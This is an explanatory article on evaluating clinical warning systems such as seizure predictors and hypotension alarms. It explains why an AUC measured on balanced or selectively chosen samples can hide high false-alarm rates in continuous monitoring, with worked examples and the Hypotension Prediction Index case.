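# Evaluating clinical warning systems: AUC on balanced samples and false alarms per hour on continuous recordings

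## What a clinical warning system does and how it is tested

A clinical warning system is software that reads measurements from a patient and raises an alarm when a harmful event seems likely soon. In epilepsy, the event is a seizure and the measurement is usually the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Similar systems monitor blood pressure during surgery to warn before it falls too low. Others monitor the pulse, breathing and blood tests of patients on hospital wards to warn before they deteriorate.

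Researchers test these systems in two ways. Some select stretches of recording from shortly before events and from times far from any event, then measure how well the software tells the two apart. They usually report the result as an AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Other researchers run the software over the full recording in order and count the events it warned of and the false alarms it raised. A system that does fairly well on the first test can turn out to be nearly useless on the second.

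### One patient, from signal to response

From 2010 the company NeuroVista tested an implanted seizure advisory system in 15 people in Australia. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes its parts. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain picked up the signal, and an implanted unit sent it by radio to a device that the patient carried. Software on the device processed the signal in short segments, or windows, and calculated features from each one, such as the average amplitude at one electrode or the similarity between the signals at two. A classifier fitted to that patient's earlier recordings combined the features into a score for the likelihood of a seizure. The patient saw only a light, which was red for high likelihood, white for intermediate and blue for low.

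A warning system raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, which somebody has to choose. *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003) shows the effect of this choice on three stretches of EEG, one from an hour without a seizure and two that each end in a seizure. A high threshold produces no alarms. A lower one catches one of the seizures 20 minutes ahead but also raises a false alarm in the seizure-free hour. A threshold low enough to catch both seizures adds a second false alarm. Researchers who report only the percentage of seizures caught can therefore reach 100% by lowering the threshold far enough.

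The amount of warning needed depends on the response to the alarm. A patient who has to climb out of a swimming pool or stay away from a busy street needs at least tens of seconds, while an implanted stimulator might need only a few. Winterhalder and colleagues therefore attach two periods to every alarm. The minimum lead time (their "seizure prediction horizon") is the shortest useful gap between alarm and seizure. The warning period (their "seizure occurrence period") follows, and the alarm is correct only if the seizure starts within it. False alarms can cause needless fear, lead to unnecessary doses or stimulation, and eventually make the patient ignore the alarms.

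### Prediction and detection

A detector recognises a seizure that has already begun. Sensors that record muscle activity detect convulsive seizures with a median delay of nine seconds, according to *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*. For wearable devices that do not record EEG, *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* reports average delays of about 7 to 83 seconds. An alarm with such a delay can still call a carer, but it comes too late for a swimmer to get out of the water before the seizure. A predictor has to sound its alarm before the seizure starts, when the signal may contain only faint signs of it, or none.

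The line between prediction and detection depends on what counts as the start of the event. *Prediction of epileptic seizures* (Litt and Echauz, 2002) notes that in temporal-lobe epilepsy, electrodes close to the source show an unmistakable seizure 7 to 10 seconds before the first outward sign. An alarm during those seconds comes before the symptoms but is still detection, because the seizure is already visible in the recording.

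Studies blur the distinction between predicting and detecting seizures often enough to matter. For their systematic review, *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, Alasade, Gehani and colleagues (2026) read 94 articles in full and excluded 21 because they only detected or classified seizures, the most common reason for exclusion. They also treat forecasting, which estimates the risk over a broader period ahead, as a third task. *Seizure Diaries and Forecasting With Wearables* argues that false alarms matter less in forecasting because nobody expects every period of high risk to end in a seizure.

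### Samples, counts and the AUC

To test a predictor on selected samples, researchers first label the recording. A pre-event sample (preictal, in epilepsy research) comes from a set period before an event, and an inter-event sample (interictal) comes from a time away from any event. Definitions vary between studies. In *CG-MambaNet*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a ten-second window as pre-event if it ends within the 30 minutes before a seizure, and as inter-event if no seizure occurred in the four hours before or after it. A window from 90 minutes before a seizure therefore belongs to neither class. The pre-event label depends only on when the seizure occurred, whether or not anything in the brain had changed by the time of the window.

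In a hypothetical example, a test has 100 windows of each kind, and the model flags every window whose score passes the threshold.

| | Pre-event windows | Inter-event windows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of pre-event windows that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of inter-event windows that it does not flag, here 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-positive fraction. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged windows that are pre-event, here 80 of 90, or 89%.

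Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so they do not change if the tester adds more windows of the other kind. PPV uses both columns, so it does change. With 1,000 inter-event windows and the same specificity, there would be 100 false flags and 80 true ones, and PPV would drop to 44%. A balanced sample inflates PPV because it contains a far larger share of pre-event windows than real monitoring would.

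All these figures are for one threshold. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive fraction as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the model flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. The counts in the table give one point on it, (0.10, 0.80). AUC is the area under this curve.

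The area is the probability that a randomly picked pre-event window scores higher than a randomly picked inter-event window, with ties counting half. Suppose three pre-event windows score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three inter-event windows score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The pre-event window scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, the order in which the windows occurred or the number of hours they came from.

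### The two kinds of test

*The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models* (2022), a review, calls sorting samples "segment-based" evaluation, and other researchers call it "sample-based". Its unit is the window, and its results are window sensitivity, specificity and AUC. The other kind of test, "event-based" or "alarm-based", goes through the recording in time order, turns the scores into alarms and compares the alarms with the seizures. Its main results are event sensitivity (the share of seizures preceded by a valid alarm) and the number of false alarms per hour.

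Andrade, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases*, evaluated the same method with both kinds of test. They fitted a logistic regression to each patient's earlier seizures and tested it on the later ones, scoring scalp EEG in five-second windows. For the alarm test, they smoothed the scores, raised an alarm when the result passed 0.7, and blocked further alarms for a while after each one.

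In 40 patients from a European database, the models flagged 42% of pre-seizure windows on average, with a specificity of 69% and an AUC of 0.56. As alarm systems, they caught 13% of the seizures and raised 0.36 false alarms per hour, or roughly one every three hours. Andrade and colleagues moved the seizure times at random to measure how well each model would do by chance. Across these 40 patients and six from a children's hospital in Boston, 45 of the 46 models beat chance when scored on samples, and 6 did when scored on alarms.

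Some of that gap comes from the alarm rule. Andrade and colleagues call their threshold of 0.7 conservative, and a lower one would have caught more seizures but raised more false alarms. The AUC was also only 0.56, slightly better than chance, which was evidently enough for nearly everyone to pass the sample test.

They could not run the alarm test on ten further subjects, whose data came as separate files marked preictal or interictal. Without the times or order of the files, they could not reconstruct the continuous recordings needed to measure false alarms per hour.

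### Two meanings of "FPR"

The abbreviation FPR is confusing because it means different things in the two kinds of test. In a sample test it is the false-positive fraction, the share of inter-event windows wrongly flagged as positive, but in an alarm test it is the false prediction rate, the number of false alarms per hour. Careful writers label the hourly rate "FPR/h". The 2022 review lists both definitions in one table.

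Chen and colleagues' results for a single model show how much measures of false alarms can differ. On the Boston recordings, its specificity was 76.5%, which makes the false-positive fraction 0.235. They also report 112.4 false windows per hour and, after merging runs of high scores into single alarms, 0.32 false alarms per hour. The specificity and the number of false windows don't quite agree, since 23.5% of the 360 ten-second windows in an hour is about 85. Although 0.235 and 0.32 are close in value, the first is a fraction of windows and the second is a number of alarms per hour.

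Published studies also sometimes omit the unit. In their summary of 17 studies, Alasade and colleagues had to copy some false prediction rates "as reported", including one of 0.058 with no unit. This would mean one false alarm about every 17 hours if the rate is in alarms per hour, but about 21 false flags every hour if it is a fraction of ten-second windows.

### Why researchers select samples

Continuous recordings come closer to real use, but researchers also test on other samples, partly because the events are rare. Winterhalder and colleagues cite an average of about three seizures a month for people with focal epilepsy that drugs do not control. If the pre-event period is 30 minutes long, a month of recording contains an hour and a half of pre-event signal and more than 700 hours of other signal. A model trained on that mixture can score well by never flagging anything, so researchers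 often remove some of the inter-event windows before training. This does not harm the test as long as they leave the test data intact. Chen and colleagues balanced their training and validation data but did not change the test patient's windows.

Cost is the other reason. NeuroVista planned for 100 to 200 gigabytes of recordings per patient, and in 2005 its engineers built a cluster of 120 computing nodes to handle the data. They gathered recordings from more than 200 hospital patients with electrodes inside the skull, and neurologists marked when the seizures began. DiLorenzo and colleagues say that few university groups could afford anything similar, and that many earlier studies had fewer than a dozen patients. A few dozen well-chosen segments are a sensible start for finding out whether the EEG changes at all before a seizure. The problem arises when people treat the result as evidence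 about a warning device.

### The problem up to 2003

Litt and Echauz trace the first serious attempt at seizure prediction to Viglione and colleagues in 1970. Using seven seizures from five patients, their system distinguished pre-seizure EEG from other EEG correctly 90% of the time on average, but they tested it on the same stretches of EEG they had used to train it. The project led to a patent for a wearable electronic warning device. The device predicted a high proportion of seizures but gave too many false warnings, possibly because of interference in the scalp EEG. Limited computers and doubts about asking patients to wear electrodes throughout their waking hours held the work back, and it stopped in the mid-1970s.

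Interest in seizure prediction revived in the late 1980s and the 1990s with mathematical tools from chaos theory, but the recordings stayed short. In 1998 a Paris group published evidence that seizures could be anticipated, using pre-seizure segments totaling 6.3 hours. Such data can show how often a method reacts before a seizure but reveal little about how often it reacts when no seizure is coming. Winterhalder and colleagues complained that most studies had examined either too little seizure-free recording to measure this or none.

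Also in 1998, Osorio, Frei and Wilkinson proposed that researchers judge both detection and prediction methods by sensitivity together with the rate of false predictions. Judging by that complaint five years later, few researchers seem to have done so. In a 2002 review of the field, Litt and Echauz found no controlled prospective study in a peer-reviewed journal, only an early effort in a conference abstract. They still thought the evidence was strong that temporal-lobe seizures can be predicted at least 20 minutes ahead.

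Winterhalder and colleagues then applied Osorio's proposal to the Paris group's later method, the "dynamical similarity index", which compares the current EEG with a quiet reference stretch. Their data covered 88 seizures from 21 patients, with the 50 minutes before each seizure and 24 seizure-free hours per patient. With a warning period of 30 minutes and between 1 and 3.6 false predictions allowed per day, the method predicted 21 to 42% of the seizures. Even one false prediction a day is about ten times the rate at which such patients have seizures in ordinary life.

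This test still used selected stretches of recording, though much longer ones than before. *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?* (2021) recounts that the field was by then moving to continuous recordings, lasting several days, from patients awaiting surgery. Selected samples came back into use in the following decade, when entrants in public contests had to classify short clips as preictal or interictal.

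## From AUC to the number of false alarms

If a researcher balances a seizure predictor's test sample by randomly discarding most of the inter-event windows, the AUC will on average be the same as with every window included. This makes AUC convenient for comparing models, because it doesn't matter how many windows of each kind were available. It also means that an AUC can't be used to work out how rare the events are or how often the model makes a decision, and the number of false alarms depends on both.

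### Why AUC does not depend on how rare events are

In the earlier six-window example, the pre-event scores were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the inter-event scores were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The pre-event window scored higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC was 8/9. If the researcher removes one inter-event window at random, three outcomes are equally likely. Without the 0.6, the pre-event window scores higher in all six remaining pairs and the AUC is 1. Without either the 0.3 or the 0.2, it scores higher in five of the six and the AUC is 5/6. The average of 1, 5/6 and 5/6 is 8/9, the value for the full set.

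Random thinning does not bias the AUC, although the AUC of a single thinned sample can be above or below the full value and varies more when the sample is small. Nor does it bias the ROC curve as a whole, because each axis is a proportion within one kind of window.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, checked this with simulated scores. They drew 10,000 cases per simulation, with 1, 9 or 99 negative cases for every positive one, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median AUC was the same at all three ratios. The AUC also remained stable when they randomly added or removed negatives in real antibody data. It rose when they added only negatives with very low scores, so the rule holds only when negatives are selected at random.

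Accuracy, PPV and the area under the precision-recall curve combine counts from both kinds of window, so they change with the proportion of positive windows. The precision-recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold moves, and researchers usually estimate the area under it with average precision. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built a balanced set of 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then copied each negative score until only 1% of the set was positive. The AUC was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.934 at both 50% and 5% positives, while average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463.

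Accuracy can even rank a useless rule first. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, 1% of cases are positive. A rule that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, while a model that catches 80% of the positives with a specificity of 95% is right only 94.9% of the time. PPV changes most with prevalence. The 89% in the earlier table of 200 windows would fall to 0.8% if only one window in a thousand were pre-event.

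### From a fraction to an hourly rate

Each time a model scores an inter-event window, it may raise a false flag, and the probability of this is the false-positive fraction. Over H hours away from any event, a model that makes n decisions an hour makes n × H decisions, and the expected number of false flags is the false-positive fraction times n × H. Dividing by H gives the rate:

false alarms per hour = false-positive fraction × decisions per hour

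The formula counts every false flag as a separate alarm, so a system that merges neighbouring flags will raise fewer alarms than the formula gives. The formula also gives the rate per inter-event hour. The rate per hour of all monitoring is slightly lower, by 1% if 1% of the windows are pre-event.

Koutsouvelis, Chybowski and colleagues (2024), in *Preictal Period Optimization for Deep Learning-Based Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, trained a neural network separately for each of 19 cases in the Boston children's recordings. For each test seizure, they compared the pre-seizure windows with an equal number of randomly selected interictal ones. The mean AUC was 0.9935 and the mean specificity was 95.34%, which leaves a false-positive fraction of 4.66%. Each window lasted five seconds, so the network made 720 decisions an hour, and 4.66% of 720 is 33.6. They reported the same mean false-alarm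 rate, 33.6 an hour, or more than one every two minutes.

Results varied widely between children. Two children had an AUC of 0.9999, but one would have had about one false alarm an hour and the other nearly six. For the child with the lowest AUC, 0.929, the rate was 190 an hour. Koutsouvelis and colleagues counted the raw flags, whereas a working device would almost certainly merge or smooth them first. They ran their models on hours of continuous EEG because they considered the usual measures inadequate.

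### A worked example with a decision every ten minutes

To get from an AUC to a false-positive fraction, one has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The usual textbook assumption is that pre-event and inter-event scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are d apart, the difference between a random pre-event score and a random inter-event score is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

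AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.90 requires the centres to be 1.81 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.99 requires 3.29.

To flag 80% of pre-event windows, the threshold must be 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of the pre-event scores. For the model with an AUC of 0.90, this threshold is 0.97 standard deviations above the centre of the inter-event scores, and 16.6% of inter-event windows score higher. For the model with an AUC of 0.99, it is 2.45 standard deviations above the centre, and 0.72% score higher. Multiplying these percentages by the number of decisions gives the number of false flags.

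| At 80% sensitivity | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive fraction | 16.6% | 0.72% |
| False flags, one decision every 10 minutes | 1 per hour | 1 per day |
| False flags, one decision every minute | 10 per hour | 10 per day |
| False flags, one decision every 5 seconds | 119 per hour | 5 per hour |
| PPV, half of windows pre-event | 83% | 99% |
| PPV, 1% of windows pre-event | 4.6% | 53% |

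The two AUCs differ by only 0.09, but the weaker model raises 23 times as many false flags as the stronger one. If its operator raised the threshold until it also gave one false flag a day, it would flag only 26% of pre-event windows.

If 1% of windows are pre-event, 10,000 windows include 100 pre-event ones, and the model with an AUC of 0.90 flags 80 of them. It also flags about 1,640 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one in twenty flags is correct. Many patients would have an even smaller share of pre-event windows. With three seizures a month and a pre-event period of 30 minutes, about 0.2% of windows are pre-event, and the same model's PPV drops to roughly 1%. Even with an AUC of 0.99, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

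### What correlation between windows changes

The calculation does not require the windows to be independent. Ten minutes of EEG usually resemble the ten minutes before, so false flags tend to cluster, but this doesn't change their average number. It does change the number of alarms if the system merges adjacent flags. The model with an AUC of 0.90 raises about 24 false flags a day. After merging, these could produce up to 24 alarms on a day when they are scattered, but only one on a day when a loose electrode causes them all in a single four-hour run, although the false-positive fraction is the same on both days. In Chen and colleagues' results, merging reduced 112.4 false windows an hour to 0.32 alarms an hour.

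Correlation between windows also affects how many events the system catches. A 30-minute pre-seizure period contains three ten-minute windows. If the model flags each window with a probability of 80%, it will flag at least one before 99% of seizures when the three results are independent, but before only 80% when the three results are always the same.

Correlated windows also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example in which a model correctly classified 85.7% of 700 segments from 10 participants. Treating the segments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. Resampling whole participants, which accounts for the correlation within each person, gives 67.7% to 91.6%. A false-positive fraction measured on thousands of windows from a few patients is therefore much less certain than one measured on as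 many independent windows.

### Rare events on hospital wards

Hospital early warning scores, which prompt staff to check on a patient whose score passes a threshold, raise the same problem. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argue that AUC is the wrong measure for choosing between them ("C-statistic" is another name for AUC). On general wards, they put the rate of deterioration at about 0.02 per patient-day, or two for every 100 patients each day. They calculate PPV from this prevalence, p:

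PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a score has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, and two of every 100 patient-days involve a deterioration. The score flags nearly all of the deteriorations and about one of the other 98 patient-days, so about two flags in three are correct. If specificity falls to 96%, there are about four false flags per 100 patient-days, and only about one flag in three is correct. The drop of three percentage points halves the PPV because it quadruples the number of false flags.

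Romero-Brufau and colleagues also compare two illustrative scores. The first has an AUC of 0.93 and catches 85% of deteriorations at the threshold they examine, but its PPV is 11%, so staff would answer 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second has an AUC of 0.88 and catches 70% of deteriorations, with a PPV of 30% and about six calls a day. (With two deteriorations a day, a PPV of 30% would give closer to five.) Anyone choosing by AUC would pick the first score, which has a sensitivity 15 percentage points higher but produces more than twice as many calls.

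They advise reporting the sensitivity at each usable threshold together with the PPV or the number of alerts a day. They do not insist on a high PPV. Examining two or more patients for each one who is deteriorating may be worthwhile if the check is brief and the event can be fatal.

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) describes a model that scored intensive-care patients every hour for the risk of death, ventilation or drugs to support blood pressure within the next 24 hours. Deterioration followed in 2.8% of the 823,641 test samples, and the AUC was 0.786. At the threshold Sadanandan chose, specificity was 97.7%, PPV was 25% and the model flagged 27% of the positive samples. With 24 decisions a day, a false-positive fraction of 2.3% comes to about 0.55 false flags per patient-day, or 11 a day in a 20-bed unit, before any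 merging.

### Equal areas under different curves

The worked example gave one false-positive fraction for each AUC only because it assumed normal scores with equal spread. Without that assumption, models with the same AUC can have very different sensitivities at the low false-positive fractions that matter in monitoring.

Richardson and colleagues simulated such a pair, using a design from an earlier paper. Both models have an AUC of exactly 0.80. In model A, the positive scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the negative scores bunch near 0, so hardly any negatives score very high. In model B, the negative scores are spread evenly and the positive scores bunch near 1, where many negatives also lie. On the resulting ROC curves, the sensitivity at a false-positive fraction f is the fourth root of f for model A and 1 − (1 − f)⁴ for model B.

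| False-positive fraction | False flags per day, deciding every 10 minutes | Sensitivity of model A | Sensitivity of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1 | 29% | 3% |
| 10% | 14 | 56% | 34% |
| 50% | 72 | 84% | 94% |

The curves cross at a false-positive fraction of about 28%, or 40 false flags a day. Model B regains the area it lost to model A to the right of that point, where there are more false flags than any patient would tolerate. At a limit of one false flag a day, model A detects about ten times as many pre-event windows as model B.

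### Partial AUC

One remedy is partial AUC, which measures the area only up to a chosen false-positive fraction. Richardson and colleagues use a limit of 10% and rescale the area so that guessing still scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On this scale, model A gets 0.71 and model B gets 0.57. Partial AUC keeps the main advantage of the full AUC, which is that random thinning doesn't change its expected value. In Richardson and colleagues' antibody data, a neural network beat a simple baseline by 0.02 on the full AUC and by 0.07 on the partial AUC.

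However, a limit of 10% is far too high for continuous monitoring. With a decision every ten minutes, it allows 14 false flags a day, and with a decision every five seconds, it allows 72 an hour. Rearranging the conversion formula gives a better limit, which is the highest tolerable rate of false flags divided by the rate of decisions. If one false flag a day is tolerable, the limit is 0.7% for ten-minute decisions and 0.006% for five-second decisions. Merging flags would allow both limits to be higher.

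Small samples cannot measure fractions this low. With 100 inter-event windows, the smallest false-positive fraction above zero is 1%. Even if the model flags none of the 100, the true fraction could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, assuming independent windows). At one decision every ten minutes, that is four false flags a day. Randomly thinning the inter-event windows does not change the expected AUC, but it discards the data needed to measure the left-hand edge of the ROC curve.

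*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) objects to partial AUC on principle, arguing that no minimum specificity is right in itself because what is tolerable depends on how common the event is and how many events the model catches. A patient might accept three false alarms a day from a device that catches nearly every seizure, but none from one that catches only a third. The objection is weaker when the limit comes from an alarm rate that patients or staff have agreed to, though that rate is still a judgement about one particular use.

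### The dispute over precision-recall curves

The other common remedy is the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They worried that readers see a high specificity on a ROC plot and wrongly conclude that most flags are correct. In their small example, a classifier with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity is correct in 60% of its flags when there are 10 positive and 10 negative cases, but in only 33% when there are 5 positives and 15 negatives. The two sets give the same ROC point but different precision-recall points. Random guessing gives a precision-recall area about equal to the share of positives, so an area of 0.2 is poor on a balanced set but very good when 1% of cases are positive.

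Many researchers came to treat the area under this curve as the better measure when events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the claim is wrong, and their proof shows how the two areas differ.

They calculate AUC by setting the threshold at each positive case's score in turn, averaging the false-positive fractions and subtracting the average from 1. In the six-window example, the fractions are 0, 0 and 1/3, so the average is 1/9 and the AUC is again 8/9. For the precision-recall area, they first divide each fraction by the share of all cases that score above the threshold, then multiply the average by the share of negatives before subtracting it from 1. Few cases score above a high threshold,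 so dividing by their share makes mistakes among the top scores count for more. Correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top.

McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives matter most, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules, and AUC when missed cases are the main concern. In their simulations with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, choosing models by precision-recall area mostly improved results for the group with more positives. The effect was milder on four real datasets. If the same thing happens when researchers pool several patients' recordings, the patients with frequent seizures would dominate the choice of model.

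Others defend AUC. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). In their view, AUC is meant to measure only how well a model separates two groups. They add that no AUC value, however high, shows that a model is useful, and they recommend assessing usefulness with measures based on the costs of each kind of error. Richardson and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate PPV from a point on the ROC curve and the share of positives, so the curve conceals nothing. They tried to make precision-recall areas comparable between datasets by subtracting or dividing out the share of positives, but neither method worked.

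Researchers still dispute the use of AUC on imbalanced data. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, studied data with under 3% positives and found that AUC can hide important differences between models when one kind of error is worse than the other. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, call AUC insufficient for imbalanced clinical data, even after rebalancing. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes the area under the precision-recall curve as far more informative when disease is rare.

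Both sides accept that AUC stays fixed when the share of positives changes and that precision does not, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that AUC is an incomplete summary. They disagree about whether a summary of a model should depend on the share of positives. For a warning system, the precision-recall curve has an advantage if events are as rare in the test data as in the patient's life, because users can then read off what share of flags would be correct. That advantage disappears on a balanced sample, where the area under the curve depends on a ratio the researcher chose.

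Even at realistic ratios, the precision-recall area is hard to compare between groups of patients. Sadanandan's model had an area of 0.267 on samples with at least 80% of their measurements missing and 0.089 on the rest. The first group deteriorated more than twice as often, which alone raises the area, but its AUC was also higher. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the precision-recall curve is imprecise in small samples with few events, which describes most seizure recordings. It also notes that the AUC and the precision-recall area can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross.

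Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how often the model decides. Suppose a seizure predictor switches from ten-minute windows to five-second windows, and its sensitivity and false-positive fraction stay the same. The half hour before each seizure still makes up the same share of the recording, so PPV and the whole precision-recall curve are unchanged, but the predictor raises 120 times as many false flags per hour. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early esophageal cancer, also warns that neither area shows the burden of false alarms.

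Radiologists often use a free-response ROC curve to evaluate software that marks suspicious spots on scans. *ESR Essentials* explains that the horizontal axis of this curve shows the average number of false marks per image instead of the false-positive fraction. The equivalent for a monitor is a plot of sensitivity against false alarms per hour. For unmerged flags, the ROC curve already has the right shape, so the researcher only has to multiply the horizontal axis by the number of decisions per hour. With a decision every ten minutes, the axis runs from 0 to 6 false flags an hour, and a patient could tolerate only the rates in a thin strip at the left.

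## How the choice of comparison samples raises AUC

Randomly discarding windows between events does not change the expected AUC, but researchers seldom discard them at random. They tend to keep windows that are clearly normal and drop those that are close to an event, borderline or hard to read. A warning system is most likely to raise false alarms on the dropped windows, so excluding them raises the AUC without any change to the model.

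The best-documented case of comparison samples raising AUC is the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial system that warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery. Its reported AUC was 0.95 when two researchers at Aarhus University noticed how its developers had chosen those samples.

### Buffers, borderline values and artefacts

Many studies exclude a buffer around each event, such as the four hours on either side of a seizure in Chen and colleagues' study. This makes sense in training because the EEG may already be changing before a seizure and takes time to settle afterwards. But a device that a patient wears all day also scores the hours inside the buffer. If its score starts to climb 90 minutes before a seizure and the warning period is 30 minutes, an alarm then is false, but the test contains no window from that time. A patient who had a seizure every eight hours would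 have no inter-event windows.

Buffers can be much shorter. In *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict low blood pressure within the next five minutes. They dropped samples in which the pressure fell in the sixth minute, because they did not want to penalise an alarm for being slightly early. At the bedside such alarms still occur, and somebody has to count them as right or wrong.

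Researchers also remove borderline values. If low pressure means below 65 mmHg and normal means above 75, a patient whose pressure stays around 70 belongs to neither class. The developers of the index used these limits, and so did *Short-Term Event Prediction in the Operating Room (STEP-OP) of Five-Minute Intraoperative Hypotension*, which describes a deep-learning model intended to replace the index.

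Artefacts are stretches where the signal is wrong, for instance because a nurse is flushing the arterial line. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, excluded 1.1% of arterial catheter readings and 2.1% of finger cuff readings as artefacts. The 1.1% comes to about 40 seconds of every hour, or two of the study's 20-second readings. Excluding them does no harm if the monitor rejects the same readings in real time, but otherwise each one could set off a false alarm.

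Chaari and colleagues applied a stricter filter, keeping only patients whose pressure signal was at least 90% clean over the whole operation. This removed 193 of 2,576 patients. No monitor could apply this rule, because the percentage is available only after the operation ends.

Researchers sometimes also exclude events that are hard to predict. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a narrative review, the index's developers left out low pressure caused by clinical interventions, such as clamping a blood vessel or repositioning the patient. The signal before a surgeon applies a clamp may show no sign of the coming fall in pressure, so a predictor would probably miss many of these events.

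### How the index's developers chose their samples

Edwards Lifesciences sells the index as part of a monitoring system. It uses the arterial pressure waveform, the rise and fall of pressure with each heartbeat, to predict hypotension, which the developers defined as a mean arterial pressure (MAP) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Hatib and colleagues introduced the index in 2018. They examined 3,022 features of the waveform and more than 2.6 million combinations of them, kept 23, and combined these by logistic regression into a number from 0 to 100. The monitor raises an alarm at 85.

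Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, quote the selection rule from the 2018 paper. A positive sample was the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension began, whatever the pressure at that moment. For negative samples, the developers took the centre reading of 30-minute stretches that were at least 20 minutes from any hypotension and had every reading above 75 mmHg. Every negative sample was therefore at least 35 minutes from the nearest event, with pressure above 75 mmHg for 15 minutes on each side.

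This rule excludes many ordinary situations. Negative samples cannot come from a patient whose pressure is 72 and then recovers, a patient at 80 whose pressure dips to 70 ten minutes later and comes back up, or a patient at 80 who will become hypotensive in half an hour. An alarm in any of these cases would be false or far too early, but the test would not count it.

The buffers alone can take up most of an operation. In Davies and colleagues' data, the median patient was monitored for 230 minutes and had four hypotensive events, and the median event lasted two minutes. If the buffers didn't overlap, four two-minute events and their buffers would cover 168 of the 230 minutes. Negative samples could come only from the remaining 62 minutes, and only where the pressure stayed above 75 for half an hour.

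Enevoldsen and Vistisen became suspicious because of the shape of the ROC curve. At one threshold, the index had a specificity of about 100% and a sensitivity above 60%, which would mean that it could predict most hypotension five minutes ahead without any false alarms. The selection rule could explain this. Every negative sample had a pressure above 75, so any sample below 75 had to be positive. A classifier that used only the current pressure could therefore achieve perfect specificity on these data.

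### The effect on the ROC curve

Enevoldsen and Vistisen illustrated the problem with simulated pressure readings. They drew readings that preceded hypotension from one normal distribution and readings that preceded normal pressure from another with a higher mean, so current pressure was a modest predictor. When they deleted every reading below 75 from the second group, the AUC rose markedly and the ROC curve bent towards perfect specificity, much like the published curve.

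To see the same effect with round numbers, suppose that readings before hypotension have a mean of 70 mmHg, readings before normal pressure have a mean of 80, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The means are one standard deviation apart, so the AUC of current pressure is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. A simple alarm goes off whenever the pressure is below 75.

| | All normal readings | Only normal readings above 75 |
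|---|---|---|
| AUC of current pressure | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity of an alarm below 75 | 69% | 69% |
| Specificity of an alarm below 75 | 69% | 100% |

The deletion removes 31% of the normal readings. When one of these is paired with a random reading from before hypotension, the pressure before hypotension is lower only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. For the other 69% of normal readings, it is lower 90% of the time. The original AUC is the weighted average of these figures (0.31 × 0.46 + 0.69 × 0.90 ≈ 0.76), and the selected AUC is 0.90. In real monitoring, the alarm would still go off on 31% of normal readings.

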